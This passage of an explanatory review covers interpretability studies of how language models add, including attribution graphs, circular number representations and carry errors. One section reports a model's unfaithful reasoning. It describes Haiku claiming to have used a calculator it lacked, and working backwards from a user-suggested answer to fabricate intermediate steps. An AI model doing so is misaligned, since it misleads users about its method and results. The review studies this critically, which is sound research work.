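The swap covers only one citation, and for the two tables the only evidence is that the feature is active where its arithmetic fits. Even so, a rule tied to the format of written sums would not be active in any of these places. The study does not explain how the model detects that addition is needed, or how it retrieves the right numbers when one of them, such as 1959, is not in the text.

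In the examples so far, the model has to write the sum itself. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the sum is only an intermediate step, and the model correctly answers 27. According to the graph, the features for 4 + 5 raise the score of "9" by default. Other features respond to the type of expression and indicate that a multiplication is still to come. When these are active, the features for 4 + 5 also activate later features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues think the model may reuse its lookup features this way in general, with the context determining how the result is used.

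### The model's account of its own method

The researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in an ordinary chat, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer in the chat and found the same features as in the bare sum, so the difference in prompts does not account for the mismatch between Haiku's explanation and the traced computation.

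Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests why the model's explanation differs from its computation. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it has to learn to do the addition itself without such a guide, so the two need not match.

This example shows why a model's explanation should not be treated as a record of its calculation. It does not show that the model lied, which would require it to know its real method and conceal it. The explanation is partly right, since the school method also involves looking up that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. The explanation and the graph differ on the tens digit, which the explanation attributes to a carry and the graph to a rough estimate. Because the graph is incomplete, not finding a carry in it is weaker evidence than finding one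 would be.

The result also does not extend to all written reasoning. Haiku was explaining an answer it had already given, but steps that a model writes before answering can be part of the calculation. In another example from the same study, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 while working through a problem, and its attribution graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

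The model did less well when the problem called for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot readily compute. In one case, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match it. In the square-root problem, the model gave the correct value whatever the user suggested.

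### Limits of attribution graphs

Each graph describes one prompt. The operand plots and the fixed weights extend the account to other two-digit sums, but most other behaviours can't be laid out in a complete grid like addition's 10,000 cases. Anthropic reports that it takes a person a few hours to understand the graph of even a short prompt. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Addition is an unusually orderly task, which may have made its graph clearer than most.

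The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. In the graph of 36 + 59, heads carry information about both numbers to the equals sign, but the graph doesn't show why they attend to those numbers. On other tasks, this omission can remove the most important step. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter beside 1945 but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs.

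To suppress a feature in the addition experiments, the researchers set it to the negative of its normal value, because setting features to zero often changes the answer too little. In an experiment on synonyms, they had to insert features at six times their usual strength. They think such strong interventions are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The experiments therefore show that a feature can push the answer in the expected direction, but not how much it normally contributes.

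A more basic problem is that the substitute may reach the same outputs as the model by a different route. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to the way different algorithms can sort the same list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small artificial model whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes.

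This matters for 36 + 59 because the main finding is that Haiku uses short, parallel paths. If Haiku calculated a carry in one layer and used it in a later one, a transcoder might hide that sequence. The interventions make a hidden sequence less likely, since they changed Haiku itself and the two paths responded separately. They do not rule it out, because the researchers used the transcoder's features to choose what to change.

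In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at Goodfire tested the method on a task whose mechanism was already partly known, in which GPT-2 small has to name a year later than the start of a war. Several of the transcoder's almost 590,000 features plainly concerned larger numbers, but some of these behaved differently from the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had found. Those neurons favour years after the starting year, whichever year that is. One of the most influential features favoured years ending in numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 1762 even for a war that began in 1790.

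Goodfire had selected its features from the graph of a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711. Almost any large number is a valid answer to that prompt, so a feature that favours large numbers is useful there but misleading on many other prompts. The researchers could see this only after running the features on about 100 starting years.

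## Numbers as circles and a shared addition mechanism

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn exact procedures. Researchers have worked out several in detail, the best known of which adds numbers by adding angles. They have looked for similar methods in general language models, and the most detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B. To name the month six months after August, this model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It represents the sum as positions on several circles, and 28 neurons in one layer perform much of the computation. The evidence for the intermediate sum is strong, but it is less clear how the neurons combine the two numbers or how the model gets from 14 to February.

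### Adding numbers by adding angles

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed point, as hours do on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around at 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually added nearly all the other pairs correctly.

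The network places each number on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour covers 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding these angles gives 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. It can calculate the coordinates of the sum with two trigonometric identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

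sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The point for 10 o'clock has coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and the point for 3 o'clock has coordinates (0, 1). The cosine of the sum is therefore 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87 × 1) = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 1 o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1 and every other candidate scores less. But with 113 numbers in order around one circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score less than 0.002 above the numbers next to it. The network avoids this by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one of them, consecutive numbers are about 45° apart. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would have a total score of 5 and the next number up about −2.

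Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing frequencies from the network's calculation. Without the five that define these circles, the network did no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

The network's accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly, as is typical of grokking, but the circles had formed gradually before that. An algorithm can therefore develop gradually, which weakens an argument from Nikankin and colleagues. They took the absence of a sudden change during Pythia's training as a sign that the model had no separate algorithm.

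### Same circles, different calculations

This method became known as the Clock algorithm, but a network that stores numbers on circles doesn't have to use it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition that wraps around at 59. Some of the networks averaged the two points instead of adding the angles, a method the researchers call Pizza.

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoint between 11 and 2, because both pairs add up to 1. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

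The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Nearly opposite numbers give a weak signal for the same reason. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

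Small changes to a network's width or attention strength determined which method it learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure that approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers.

A mechanism can also look disorderly when researchers analyse it in the wrong way. Networks that had learned modular multiplication appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a few clean circles in such a network after ordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For example, when numbers wrap around at 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³. Their product is 3⁵, which equals 5, so the network can calculate 2 × 6 by adding the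 exponents 2 and 3.

### An exact procedure for carrying

Modular addition on a single circle involves no carrying. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* studies carries in 46 small models trained from scratch to add, subtract or do both. The numbers had 5 to 15 digits, and the training data included extra examples of long chains of carries. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

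The accurate models add from left to right by sorting the columns into three types. A column that totals 10 or more produces a carry, and one that totals 8 or less does not. A column that totals 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the right, so the models use the columns to its right to determine whether it does.

In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens both total 9, so both are uncertain until the carry from the units settles them.

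An automated search found all the steps of this procedure in each of the 27 accurate models that did addition, although the steps were not always in the same attention heads. In a five-digit model, the researchers kept the 48 components that the search had matched to a step and replaced the activations of the other 104 with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy. When they kept 48 random components instead, it got nothing right. In a harsher test, they replaced the other components' activations with ones from different questions, and the model retained only 62% of its accuracy, so the 48 components may not be the complete mechanism.

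These models show that a transformer can learn an exact procedure for carrying. But they were trained only on arithmetic, with practically unlimited examples, so a language model trained on ordinary text may learn something different. The paper contrasts their procedure with the lookup tables and rough estimates in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

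They found that the models' representation of a number resembles a helix. On a spiral staircase, a person goes round in circles while steadily rising. In the same way, a number's representation moves around several circles and along one straight line as the number grows. The formula for a number a is

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each period T. The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix, fitted to the model's activations, that converts these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. Researchers call the circular parts Fourier features. The circle with period 10 puts 7, 17 and 27 in the same place, so a number's position on it gives the last digit.

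To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum and replaced its representation of the first number with one for a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer.

| Replacement | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The model's real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
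| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation, and most of that came from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The helix did worse than the nine main directions on three other tasks: dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. So the model's representation of numbers probably has some structure that the helix doesn't capture.

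GPT-J appears to add in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the equals sign. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum there, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum in the other two models, and concluded that all three use the Clock algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. They identified the helices for the two numbers and for the sum, but could not isolate the step that turns the first two into the third. The Pizza method also starts with numbers on circles and produces a position on a circle for the sum, so the helices alone don't distinguish it from the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this gap and say the Clock may be one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the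 answer in Llama, the most accurate of the three models.

The helix is compatible with many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. A neuron that fires for every number ending in 8 has a period of 10, so researchers might describe it as either a heuristic or part of a circle. The digit edits by Du and colleagues also fit a circle with period 10.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. The model could instead move halfway round a circle, since it arranges the months that way too.

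The model's mistakes are one sign of this. With steps of up to 24 months, Llama got every question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% right when it fell in a later year. On a circle, going past December would be no harder than any other step.

To trace the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the method that Sasaki and colleagues had used on quantities with units. Take the questions "two months after April" and "six months after October". If certain directions in the model's activations hold the starting month, copying only those from the second question should turn the first into "two months after October", and the model should answer December. The swap is

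new activation = first + R × Rᵀ × (second − first)

where the columns of R are the directions. The search adjusts R until the swap produces the expected answer as often as possible, while the model itself stays the same.

In questions about months, eight of the 4,096 directions were enough for these swaps. On question pairs that the search had not used, swapping the starting month worked 93.4% of the time, and swapping the number of months worked 97.5% of the time. The researchers made both swaps at the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the researchers could swap the answer instead. This suggests that the MLP combines the month with the number. The same change occurred at this layer for questions about weekdays and hours, and for ordinary sums.

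This kind of search is designed to find directions that produce the expected result, so swapping activations between tasks is a stronger test. When the researchers copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. With sums in the same range, these swaps worked about as often as Llama normally answers month questions correctly.

They also copied activations in the reverse direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. It gave different numbers for questions whose sums were 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so the copied activations contained the full sum, not just the month. Copying them never raised the probability of a month.

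Overall, swaps from months to sums worked just over 60% of the time, if answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, count as successes.

The swaps also helped locate the model's mistakes. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and the 30th month, counting from January, is June. Llama gets this question wrong, but copying its activations into a sum can produce 30. Across the month questions the model answered wrongly, 63% of the swaps produced the correct sum. That is close to the overall rate, so many of the mistakes probably occur later, when the model converts the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how it makes that conversion.

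### 18 + 4 on several circles

To find out how Llama represents the sum, the researchers trained probes on ordinary addition for every period from 1 to 150. The probes for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 worked reliably. When the researchers applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, they found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. At the last token, they could not reliably detect a circle for the answer, such as a 12-month circle, until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

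Goodfire's general-audience article *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that each circle has its own small addition problem. The table shows these problems for "four hours after 18:00". The positions of 18 and 4 on each circle are their remainders after division by that circle's period.

| Period | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
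| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 |

With period 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 7, which wraps around to 2.

On this question, the neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified pointed strongly to the right positions on the first four circles but contributed almost nothing on the last two. The first four positions are the same for 2, 22 and 42, so another part of the model must distinguish 22:00 from 02:00. The researchers think they probably missed some neurons with longer periods.

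The circles may also explain answers that are 100 too high. Since 100 is a multiple of all six periods, 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in questions about months because the sums are always small.

Circles with short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. On the circle with period 100, 17 and 18 are less than 4° apart, but on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as this explanation predicts.

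Feucht and colleagues also changed the positions on the circles directly. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so moving the positions to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and it largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because the intervention had to be so strong. The experiment shows that the circles can control the answer, but not how much they normally contribute to it.

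### The 28 neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons in the layer 18 MLP whose output vectors overlapped most with the directions that hold the sum. This gave 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons for ordinary addition. The same test gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

The researchers then set either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero.

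| Questions | Unchanged model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| 1 to 12 months ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| 1 to 7 days ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| 1 to 24 hours ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The 28 neurons clearly matter for all four tasks, and most of the other neurons in the layer are not needed. But every other layer was left intact, so the 86% does not mean the 28 neurons can add by themselves. The model also did much better than chance without them, which suggests other components can do part of the calculation. When only the 28 neurons remained in the layer, most of the additional mistakes were on sums of two large numbers, which again suggests the set lacks some neurons with long periods.

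Each neuron belongs to one of six groups, according to the period with which its activity repeats as the sum increases, and it writes to the circle with the same period. A single neuron can't specify a position on its circle, but the outputs of a group add up to a vector that points roughly to the correct position.

The structure of Llama's neurons may explain how they combine two numbers. Each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds mainly to the starting hour and the other to the number of hours to add. In neuron 8887, for instance, one reading is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number to add is one more than a multiple of 5. The trigonometric identities in the Clock algorithm also require multiplication, so these neurons might perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark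 could not find in GPT-J. However, on ordinary sums, both readings in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, so Llama may use a less tidy version of the calculation.

The evidence is weakest for weekdays. The results of swaps between weekdays and sums made sense only if Monday was numbered 5 rather than 1, while changing the circles directly worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They chose these numberings after seeing the results, so these experiments are weaker evidence than the ones with months. The ablation results don't depend on the numbering.

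Having this mechanism doesn't guarantee a right answer. Llama got only 19% of questions right when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, compared with 81% for the standard wording. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forwards.

### Similar circles in other models

Circular patterns in number representations are very common, but not every model can use them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same periods appeared in much simpler systems that only assign vectors to words. They also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

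Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple probe could recover a number's remainder from its representation. They trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored the probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For remainders after division by 10, the probe scored 85 on a transformer but close to 0 on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the period-10 pattern was stronger in the LSTM's representations.

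A probe can fail to separate numbers by their last digit even when the average positions for each digit follow a clear circle, because a period describes averages. Numbers ending in 7 may have a different average position from numbers ending in 8, but individual numbers may vary so much that the two groups overlap.

When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only how common each number was, the periods remained but the probe scores fell to chance. When they moved sequences of numbers into unrelated text, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. Models apparently learn usable remainders partly from the contexts in which people use particular numbers.

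The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects whether it develops usable circles. Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition, using a tokenizer that puts up to three digits in each token. On sums of up to nine digits, all the models developed usable circles, because each group of three digits in the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000. On sums that fit in one token, nothing has to wrap around, and what the models learned varied with the random starting weights and the training method. When they wrote numbers in base 15 instead of base 10, the usable periods were 3, 5 and 15.

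Fu and colleagues warn that earlier studies, including the one by Nanda and colleagues, inferred too much from periodic patterns. This objection is fair when patterns are the only evidence, but it is weaker against the main findings of Nanda, Kantamneni and Feucht, who also changed or removed the circles and observed the effect on the answers.

### Training a model to tidy its circles

If Llama uses these circles, making them more regular might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this on questions about months with sums of up to 96. The unmodified model got 36.3% right, which is lower than in the study by Feucht and colleagues because the new questions went up to 95 months ahead instead of 24.

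Todd and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights and kept the original ones fixed. In one version, they trained the new weights to produce the correct month. In the other, they trained them to space values evenly around each of eight circles in layer 18, four for the starting month and four for the number of months to add. This second version didn't use the correct answers, but it still required information about the questions, such as June being month 6.

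Both versions trained only on sums of up to 24. Across all the questions, the usual training raised accuracy to 71.9% and training on the circles raised it to 73.3%. The difference is too small to show that one method is better, especially since each figure comes from the best of several configurations. On a second task, learning where to break lines of text, training on an internal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but the usual training reduced it to 4.6.

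More regular circles, however, explain little of the improvement on months. When the researchers copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. The training must therefore have changed other parts of the representation that matter more. This would make sense if, as the swaps by Feucht and colleagues suggest, the original model often has the right sum but converts it to the wrong month.

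## Missed carries and misaligned digits in long addition

When language models add numbers of several dozen digits, most of their mistakes come from getting a carry wrong in a column that totals 9 or 10, or from lining the two numbers up incorrectly. Experiments on smaller open models suggest a cause for the carry errors. The models seem to estimate the sum of the columns to the right, and when that sum is close to the point where a carry begins, a small error in the estimate changes the answer. This looks more like a noisy version of one procedure than a collection of separate rules. The evidence for separate rules is stronger in multiplication and in sums whose digits form a misleading pattern.

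### Accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues tested seven systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on sums of two equally long numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random sums and asked for just the answer, so each system received 10,000 sums. If a reply contained several numbers, they counted it as correct when any of them was right.

Every model that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, although models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Running code mostly fixed the problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

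In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 5555550 and 123456 and gets 5679006. Bie and colleagues classed an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum in which one number had shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time, so almost none of the matches are accidents.

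A close carry is a column that totals 9 or 10, including any carry it receives. In 52,314 + 23,721 = 76,035, the hundreds column totals 3 + 7 = 10, so the model has to carry one to the thousands. If it misses the carry, it writes 75,035. In 52,314 + 23,621 = 75,935, the hundreds column totals 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 76,935. The researchers counted the first wrong digit from the left as a close-carry error if it was one too small and the column to its right totalled 10, or one too large and that column totalled 9.

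| Developer | Model | Share of errors that fit either description |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were misalignments. Some models also wrote answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

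The errors concentrate in close-carry columns more than chance would explain. Chance could produce more of these matches because the definition of a close-carry error depends on a single digit, but only about a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries. If the first wrong digit were random, it would fit the definition about 2% of the time. If it were always off by one, in a random column and direction, it would fit about 10% of the time.

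When the numbers had 40 to 80 digits, a close-carry error usually changed only a few digits of the answer, while a misalignment usually made most of them wrong.

### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a 12-digit number becomes four three-digit tokens, while a 13-digit number ends with a single-digit token. GPT-5 apparently makes more mistakes when a number includes a shorter token.

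Bie and colleagues looked for similar cycles in how often each model misaligned numbers. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also group digits in threes, showed a cycle of three, while the models that read single digits did not. The size of the shift also fits this explanation, because the models most often shifted a number by the length of one token, which is three places for GPT-4o and Claude and one for the Gemini and Gemma models.

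Models that tokenize each digit separately misaligned numbers more often overall, so short tokens are not the main cause of misalignment. Perhaps longer tokens help because the model has fewer of them to match up.

Misalignment errors are weak evidence for a bag of heuristics. When an answer matches a shifted sum for six or more digits, the model has added correctly but paired the wrong digits. A perfect adding procedure would make the same mistake if it received the same pairs.

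### One chance of error at each close carry

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of close-carry errors. At each close carry, the language model makes a mistake with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. If a sum contains n close carries, then

probability of a correct answer = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 2%. A sum of two 20-digit numbers has about four close carries, so the model would get it right 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% of the time. That falls to 74% with 75 digits and 15 close carries, and to 67% with 100 digits and 20 close carries. Even a small, constant error rate therefore makes long sums unreliable.

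To test this, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose p to match each model's overall error rate on them. They then checked where the first mistake fell. If errors are independent, the chance of getting i close carries right and the next one wrong is p(1 − p)ⁱ. With p at 2%, the first mistake would fall on the first close carry in 2% of sums and on the fifteenth in about 1.5%. The actual positions were often close to those predicted, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

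This result counts against the idea that models gradually lose track during a long answer, since mistakes would become more common towards the end. It would be expected if the model repeated a single procedure in every column with a fixed chance of error, but separate rules could also produce it if they failed equally often in every part of the number. The test also treats all close carries as equally difficult, which may not be true.

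Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, but Ni found that Gemini 3 still makes errors on long numbers, even with reasoning set to high.

### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes the leading digit first has to predict carries from columns it has not written yet. Baeumel and colleagues propose that models do this with a one-digit lookahead, which uses only the next column to the right.

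The rule works for 147 + 293. The tens digits add up to 4 + 9 = 13, which produces a carry whatever the units are, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the carry from the tens depends on the units, which the rule does not use, so it cannot determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

Adding more numbers makes such cases more common, because each column can receive a larger carry. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the hundreds digits add up to 6 and the tens digits to 28. The units of four numbers can contribute a carry of 0 to 3, so the tens column could total 28 to 31. The carry to the hundreds is then 2 or 3, and the rule can't determine whether the answer starts with 8 or 9. The units add up to 21 and carry 2, so the tens total 30 and the answer starts with 9.

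In the first version of the study, Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on five kinds of three-digit sum, with 100 examples of each. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens below 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Tens below 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
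| Tens above 9 | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens exactly 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens exactly 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The models had trouble exactly where the rule doesn't determine the answer, but they still did much better than guessing. A preference for one answer can't explain this. If a model had no information about the units, it would carry equally often in the last two rows, because the tens digits add up to 9 in both. Its two accuracies would then add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must use some information from the units.

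This is compatible with the earlier finding that probes could barely decode the last digit when Mistral was about to output the first one. Those probes looked for the exact digit, but the units affect the first digit only through whether they produce a carry.

Baeumel and colleagues also overstate how accurate the rule would be. They calculate that it should get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two numbers, because only one of the 19 possible totals for a pair of digits is ambiguous. But the totals are not equally common. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add to 9, so with random digits the rule should be right only 95% of the time. For four numbers, the same correction lowers the prediction from 87.8% to 85%.

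In the later version, Baeumel and colleagues describe the rule as an upper limit on the models' performance. Mistral got 94.0% of first digits right and Gemma-2-2B got 92.2%, both just under 95%, but Gemma-2-9B got 98.8%, above both the original and the corrected limit. When adding eight or more numbers, the models did worse than the rule predicts, possibly because such sums are rare in training text. The rule predicts which sums are difficult well, but is less accurate about how often models get them wrong.

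The same columns cause errors in Llama 3, although it writes three digits per token. To write the first token of 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to follow a carry from the tens, through hundreds digits that add up to 9, into the thousands. On 100 such sums, the accuracy of the thousands digit dropped sharply. It also dropped in the larger 70-billion-parameter version.

An intervention on Gemma-2-9B provides more direct evidence. Baeumel and colleagues used the groups of neurons that *Modular Arithmetic* had sorted by digit. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the tens group's activations with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. If this group signals the carry to the rest of the network, the first digit should change from 5 to 6. Over 200 such swaps, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit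 one higher rose by 48.8.

One group of neurons therefore computes whether its column produces a carry and passes the result to the next column, as a step in a digit-by-digit procedure would. The accuracies in the table suggest a second, weaker source of information about the units, which the experiment does not rule out.

When the first digit of an answer is wrong, the digits after it suggest another mechanism. When a model begins the answer to 246 + 155 = 401 with a 3, it tends to write 391. When it begins the answer to 256 + 142 = 398 with a 4, it tends to write 400. A model that computed each column separately would write 301 and 498. Instead, the later digits keep the answer close to the correct sum. This resembles the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku and suggests that at least two sources of information contribute to the answer.

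### A carry estimated on a continuous scale

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe more precisely what happens near a carry. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded its final-layer activations as it wrote each digit. They stopped each answer at the first mistake, so any digits before an error they analysed were correct.

The account uses two quantities. The column sum is the total of the digits in a column before any carry. The carry potential, Φ, is the combined value of all the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column. If r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on, then

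Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model has only a noisy estimate of this potential:

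estimated carry = (Φ + noise) rounded down

The noise is assumed to follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A mistake occurs when the noise moves the estimate past a whole number, so the risk depends on how close Φ is to one.

With σ at 0.05, the estimate for Qwen3-4B, a potential of 1.51 is nearly ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number, so noise would almost never change the carry. In 161 + 273 + 164 = 598, the tens digits add up to 19 and the units digits to 8, which gives a potential of 1.98. Noise would push this above 2 about 34% of the time, and the model would then start its answer with 6 instead of 5.

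The model's errors followed this pattern, being common when the potential was near a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. The formula accounted for about 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80). It also fitted Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with R² of at least 0.70 and noise of 0.05 and 0.07. These fits include only errors where a digit was off by one, but at the position studied most closely, 93% of Qwen3-4B's errors were of this kind. The first and last digits of the answer followed the pattern less closely.

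Adding more numbers increased the noise, from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. With noise of 0.25, even a potential exactly halfway between two whole numbers would cause an error about 5% of the time.

The carry potential also explains why close carries are the difficult columns in sums of two numbers. The potential for a column is between 0.9 and 1 if the column to its right totals 9, and between 1 and 1.1 if that column totals 10. The close carries that Bie and colleagues identified are exactly the columns that put the potential within 0.1 of the threshold of 1.

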